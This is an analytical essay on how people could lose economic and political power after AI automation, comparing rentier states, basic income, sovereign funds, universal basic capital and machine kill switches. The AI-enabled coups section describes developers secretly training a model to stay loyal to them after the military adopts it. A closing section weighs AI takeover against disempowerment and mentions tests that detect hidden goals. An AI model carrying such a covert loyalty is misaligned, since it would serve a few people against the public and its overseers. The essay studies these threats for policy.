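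The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people might become richer while controlling less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they might lose access to things they need. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, argues that a gradual and peaceful loss of power could even be good. His example is the aristocracy, which lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people regret that. The comparison works for relative disempowerment, since many aristocrats kept comfortable lives, but it doesn't apply to people who can't buy food.

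### Governments that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI income with one funded by oil. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from a natural resource. Such a government gains little from building schools because it does not need tax from educated workers. Drago and Laine expect this effect to be stronger with AI. Oil can run out and takes workers to extract, but AI keeps improving and would eventually need no workers.

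Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which taxes on AI companies reach similar levels.

Paul Krugman describes the "resource curse", the claim that resource-rich countries tend to do worse in the long run, as familiar but controversial. Countries with similar resources can treat their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had autocratic rulers and received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

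Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's ruler faced such a threat, so he had a reason to share the oil money even though he did not need his people's taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the same threat would work against a government with advanced AI, which could find the organisers early and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who gave in could also stop sharing once he felt safer.

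*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), overstates the comparison when it claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. It gives better advice when it urges governments to pass taxes on AI soon, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly recommends bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI becomes more powerful.

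### AI-enabled coups

People could also lose their influence suddenly, even if the machines still obeyed someone. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is about 1%. Someone with an army of obedient machines would not have to persuade any commanders.

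The report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. People at an AI developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and it might still be secretly loyal to them after the army started using it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup, break into computers and influence the public.

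An AI-enabled coup would be much like a takeover by AI, except that the systems throughout the government and the army would pursue the goals of a few people instead of their own. According to the report's announcement, coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected.

Whoever seized the state would also gain its power to tax and any shares it owned. Sanders's bill, for example, would put half the votes in each large AI company in the hands of a federal commission. The bill's limits on appointments would not restrain a leader who ignored the law, and such a leader could gain more power from a fund created to spread it.

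### Five forms of transfer, ordered by control

If being useful no longer protects people, it matters whether they receive an income from the machines or own some of them. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives citizens, leaving aside how much money the state raises. The table lists the weakest form of control first.

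| Form of transfer | What a citizen holds | Who could take it away | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | No enforceable claim | Any donor who stops giving | Whatever donors choose to give |
| Universal basic income | A legal right to payments, and a vote | The government | Tax revenue to cover the payments every year |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote for the politicians who oversee the fund | The government, by keeping the dividends | Enough capital to produce the payments |
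| Universal basic capital | Shares, with dividends and usually votes | A government that seizes or heavily taxes shares, or the citizen, by selling them | The same capital, and possibly lower returns |
| Capital with kill switches | Equipment that the owner can shut down | Anyone who captures the equipment or disables the switch | The same capital, the switches, and the risk of accidents or sabotage |

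With a basic income, citizens can influence AI companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. With universal basic capital, citizens receive the dividends and cast the votes themselves.

People can have less influence over a company when they own its shares directly than when a fund holds the shares for them. A fund with 20% of the votes could press the company's directors to change course. If 200 million people shared the same 20%, they would first have to agree on what they wanted. Trammell and Ho accept that citizens might have more say over companies through a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively than through scattered private shareholdings.

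Trammell and Ho include philanthropy mainly to mark one end of the range. In theory, it could last forever if rich owners valued each other's cooperation and refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving. But the owners could also all agree to stop, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

Paying every American $15,000 a year would cost about $5.1 trillion annually. At a 4% payout, a fund would need about $128 trillion, or $375,000 per person, to pay the same amount. Giving people the capital directly could be more expensive if small investors earn lower returns than a large fund. Someone with $375,000 would earn $30,000 a year at 8%, while a large fund that earned 12% would make $45,000. Small investors could reduce this gap by pooling their shares, but they would then rely on a manager.

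### A family whose payments stop

Suppose a family of four has no wages and lives on $60,000 a year from the state. The government then decides to spend the money on data centres instead.

If the family lived on a basic income, it would lose everything at once. The parents could not strike, because nobody employed them, and they could not sue if parliament had changed the law. They could vote against the government, but the next election might be three years away. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can make people depend entirely on the state just as the state stops needing them.

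If the family had saved a fifth of its income each year for ten years and earned a 10% annual return, it would have about $191,000. That would cover its usual spending for almost four years, long enough to last until the election.

A sovereign wealth fund would not protect the family's income either. Companies would pay their dividends to the state, and lawmakers could keep the money for the state, as Alaska's lawmakers already do with most of their fund's payout. But the capital would still be there, so the next government could resume payments without raising taxes.

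With universal basic capital, the family would own $1.5 million of shares and the companies would pay it directly, so the government would have no payment to stop. To take away that income, the government would have to tax or seize the shares, which would alarm other shareholders, including rich ones. But most shares are entries in an electronic register, and a government that ignored its courts could change the register. The family would also lose the income if it sold its shares to buy a larger house.

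Trammell and Ho imagine that each citizen owns valuable equipment and can direct it, shut it down or destroy it. A government would then gain little by trying to seize the equipment, because its owners could destroy it first. Citizens could also shut down their equipment together, much as workers stop work in a strike.

If households owned a fifth of a country's machines, shutting them all down would cut output by about 20%, and by more if other machines relied on them for electricity. The threat of a shutdown would be weaker in a faster-growing economy. If the number of remaining machines grew by 18% a year, output would recover in about 16 months, and if it doubled every year, in about four. Households would lose their own income during the shutdown, and the government might seize the machines before households could shut them down.

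### Giving people cash to buy their own shares

Even if owning capital makes people safer, the state could pay them a basic income and let them choose whether to buy voting shares, a family farm or nothing. Trammell and Ho consider this freedom valuable, but give three reasons why the state might provide capital instead.

People who grew up with wages and public pensions may save too little, because they have never had to live on capital. If a few people owned nearly all the machines, they could also gain too much influence over everyone. Each family that buys shares helps slightly to prevent this, but most of that benefit goes to others, so families will buy less than would be best for everyone. Trammell and Ho compare this protection with the argument of America's founders that widespread gun ownership protected people from oppression by the state, whether or not they owned a gun. A government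 could also probably manage one large portfolio, or fit millions of machines with switches, more cheaply than citizens could separately.

Any such scheme would need rules about selling shares. If people could sell freely, many would eventually have neither shares nor wages, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, as they already stop workers from drawing social security early. Such limits would take away some of the control that ownership was supposed to give.

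Trammell and Patel think the power that comes with ownership is the main reason to keep private property after full automation. If people cared only about income, the state could own everything, earn the higher returns available to a very large investor and divide the proceeds equally. That would be efficient, but everyone would depend on whoever ran the state.

### Pensioners, Norway and the right to vote

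Trammell and Ho warn that this pessimism may go too far. Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly, but also disabled and destitute people. Such payments can last even if the recipients aren't useful, because taxpayers enforce them on each other. A rich person who cheats on his taxes can expect punishment from a legal system that other taxpayers fund, and those taxpayers keep paying partly because they would be punished too if they stopped.

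Pensioners are an imperfect comparison, since most of them worked for decades and the people now paying for them expect to grow old too. Owners of machines would not expect to need a basic income. Public support for disabled people who have never worked is harder for the pessimists to explain, although many taxpayers know that they or their children could become disabled. In both cases workers, whom the state still needs, support the payments.

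A small share of a much larger economy would be enough to support everyone. Owners could easily afford to pay it, so the payments would depend on whether they were willing to make them or could be forced to.

Norway shares its oil money widely, but it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for democracies that host AI companies and much less so for dictatorships. But about 70% of the Norwegian government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs its people to work, and no country has yet tested whether democracy survives without that need.

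*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper proposing a new kind of company to hold AI agents and their assets, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They will certainly have these rights when full automation begins. The disagreement is about whether governments would keep respecting them once soldiers and workers could no longer punish violations by disobeying or striking.

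Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, each loss of influence leads to more losses, and nobody successfully fights back. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to organise against changes that threaten them, possibly before the changes arrive. A healthy bank can collapse because its customers expect it to. Similarly, people who expect to lose their influence might demand ownership or block automation while they still have jobs.

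This is a good objection, and the backlash against AI in 2026 gives it some support. But resistance would be much easier early on. A strike by half of a country's workers can stop its trains and hospitals, but a strike by the last few might go unnoticed. Wages could collapse before automation is complete, so people might have time to resist while employers still need some of them, if they recognise the cause of their falling pay and organise quickly enough.

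### Power that does not come from work

Trammell and Patel also think democracy could survive. They argue that people can have power because production needs them or because they can destroy something, and that AI may spread the second kind of power even as it removes the first. They compare power to physical fitness, which used to come from work. When machines took over the heavy work, people who wanted to stay fit started going to the gym. Societies might similarly have to maintain ordinary people's power deliberately. Trammell and Patel think trying to keep human labour essential forever is hopeless.

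People could use destructive power by mistake or in anger. If a million people each had a switch that could black out a city, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, there would be about ten blackouts a year. A switch that affected only the owner's machines would be much safer, but it would give a government less to fear. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough power to demand a say in laws and the use of resources, but not enough to devastate the world. They don't explain how to achieve this, and kill switches are the most concrete suggestion so far.

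### Whether control should still come first

People who worry about disempowerment agree with much of the control-first argument. A superintelligence that obeyed nobody could make every dividend and voting share worthless. Both sides fear a permanent loss, and some safety work would help with both dangers. A test that finds hidden goals in a model might also find a secret loyalty to the developer's chief executive. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. But it also warns that an alignment failure could cause disaster earlier and faster, which is a reason to work on control first.

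Others object to that order. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the danger that AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. Progress on control could increase this danger. If developers learned to make machines perfectly obedient while a few people owned them, those owners would no longer need anyone else's cooperation, so it would be safer to spread ownership first.

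Suppose people receive an equal share of the gains for 20 years, then the payments stop and they live at bare subsistence for the rest of the century. On the logarithmic scale, they lose roughly four fifths of the value of that share, which is as bad as lowering the chance of keeping control from 80% to 16%. A 10% chance of this happening would be as bad as lowering the chance of keeping control by about 6 percentage points. That is close to the median probability of 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome.

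On these figures, making people's share secure would deserve about as much attention as preventing a takeover. If the chance of the payments stopping were only 1%, preventing a takeover would deserve far more. No one has surveyed experts on how likely the payments are to stop, and today's oil states and pension systems provide limited evidence because their governments still need people. Those who think the danger is high want citizens to own capital before full automation, while workers can still strike for it.
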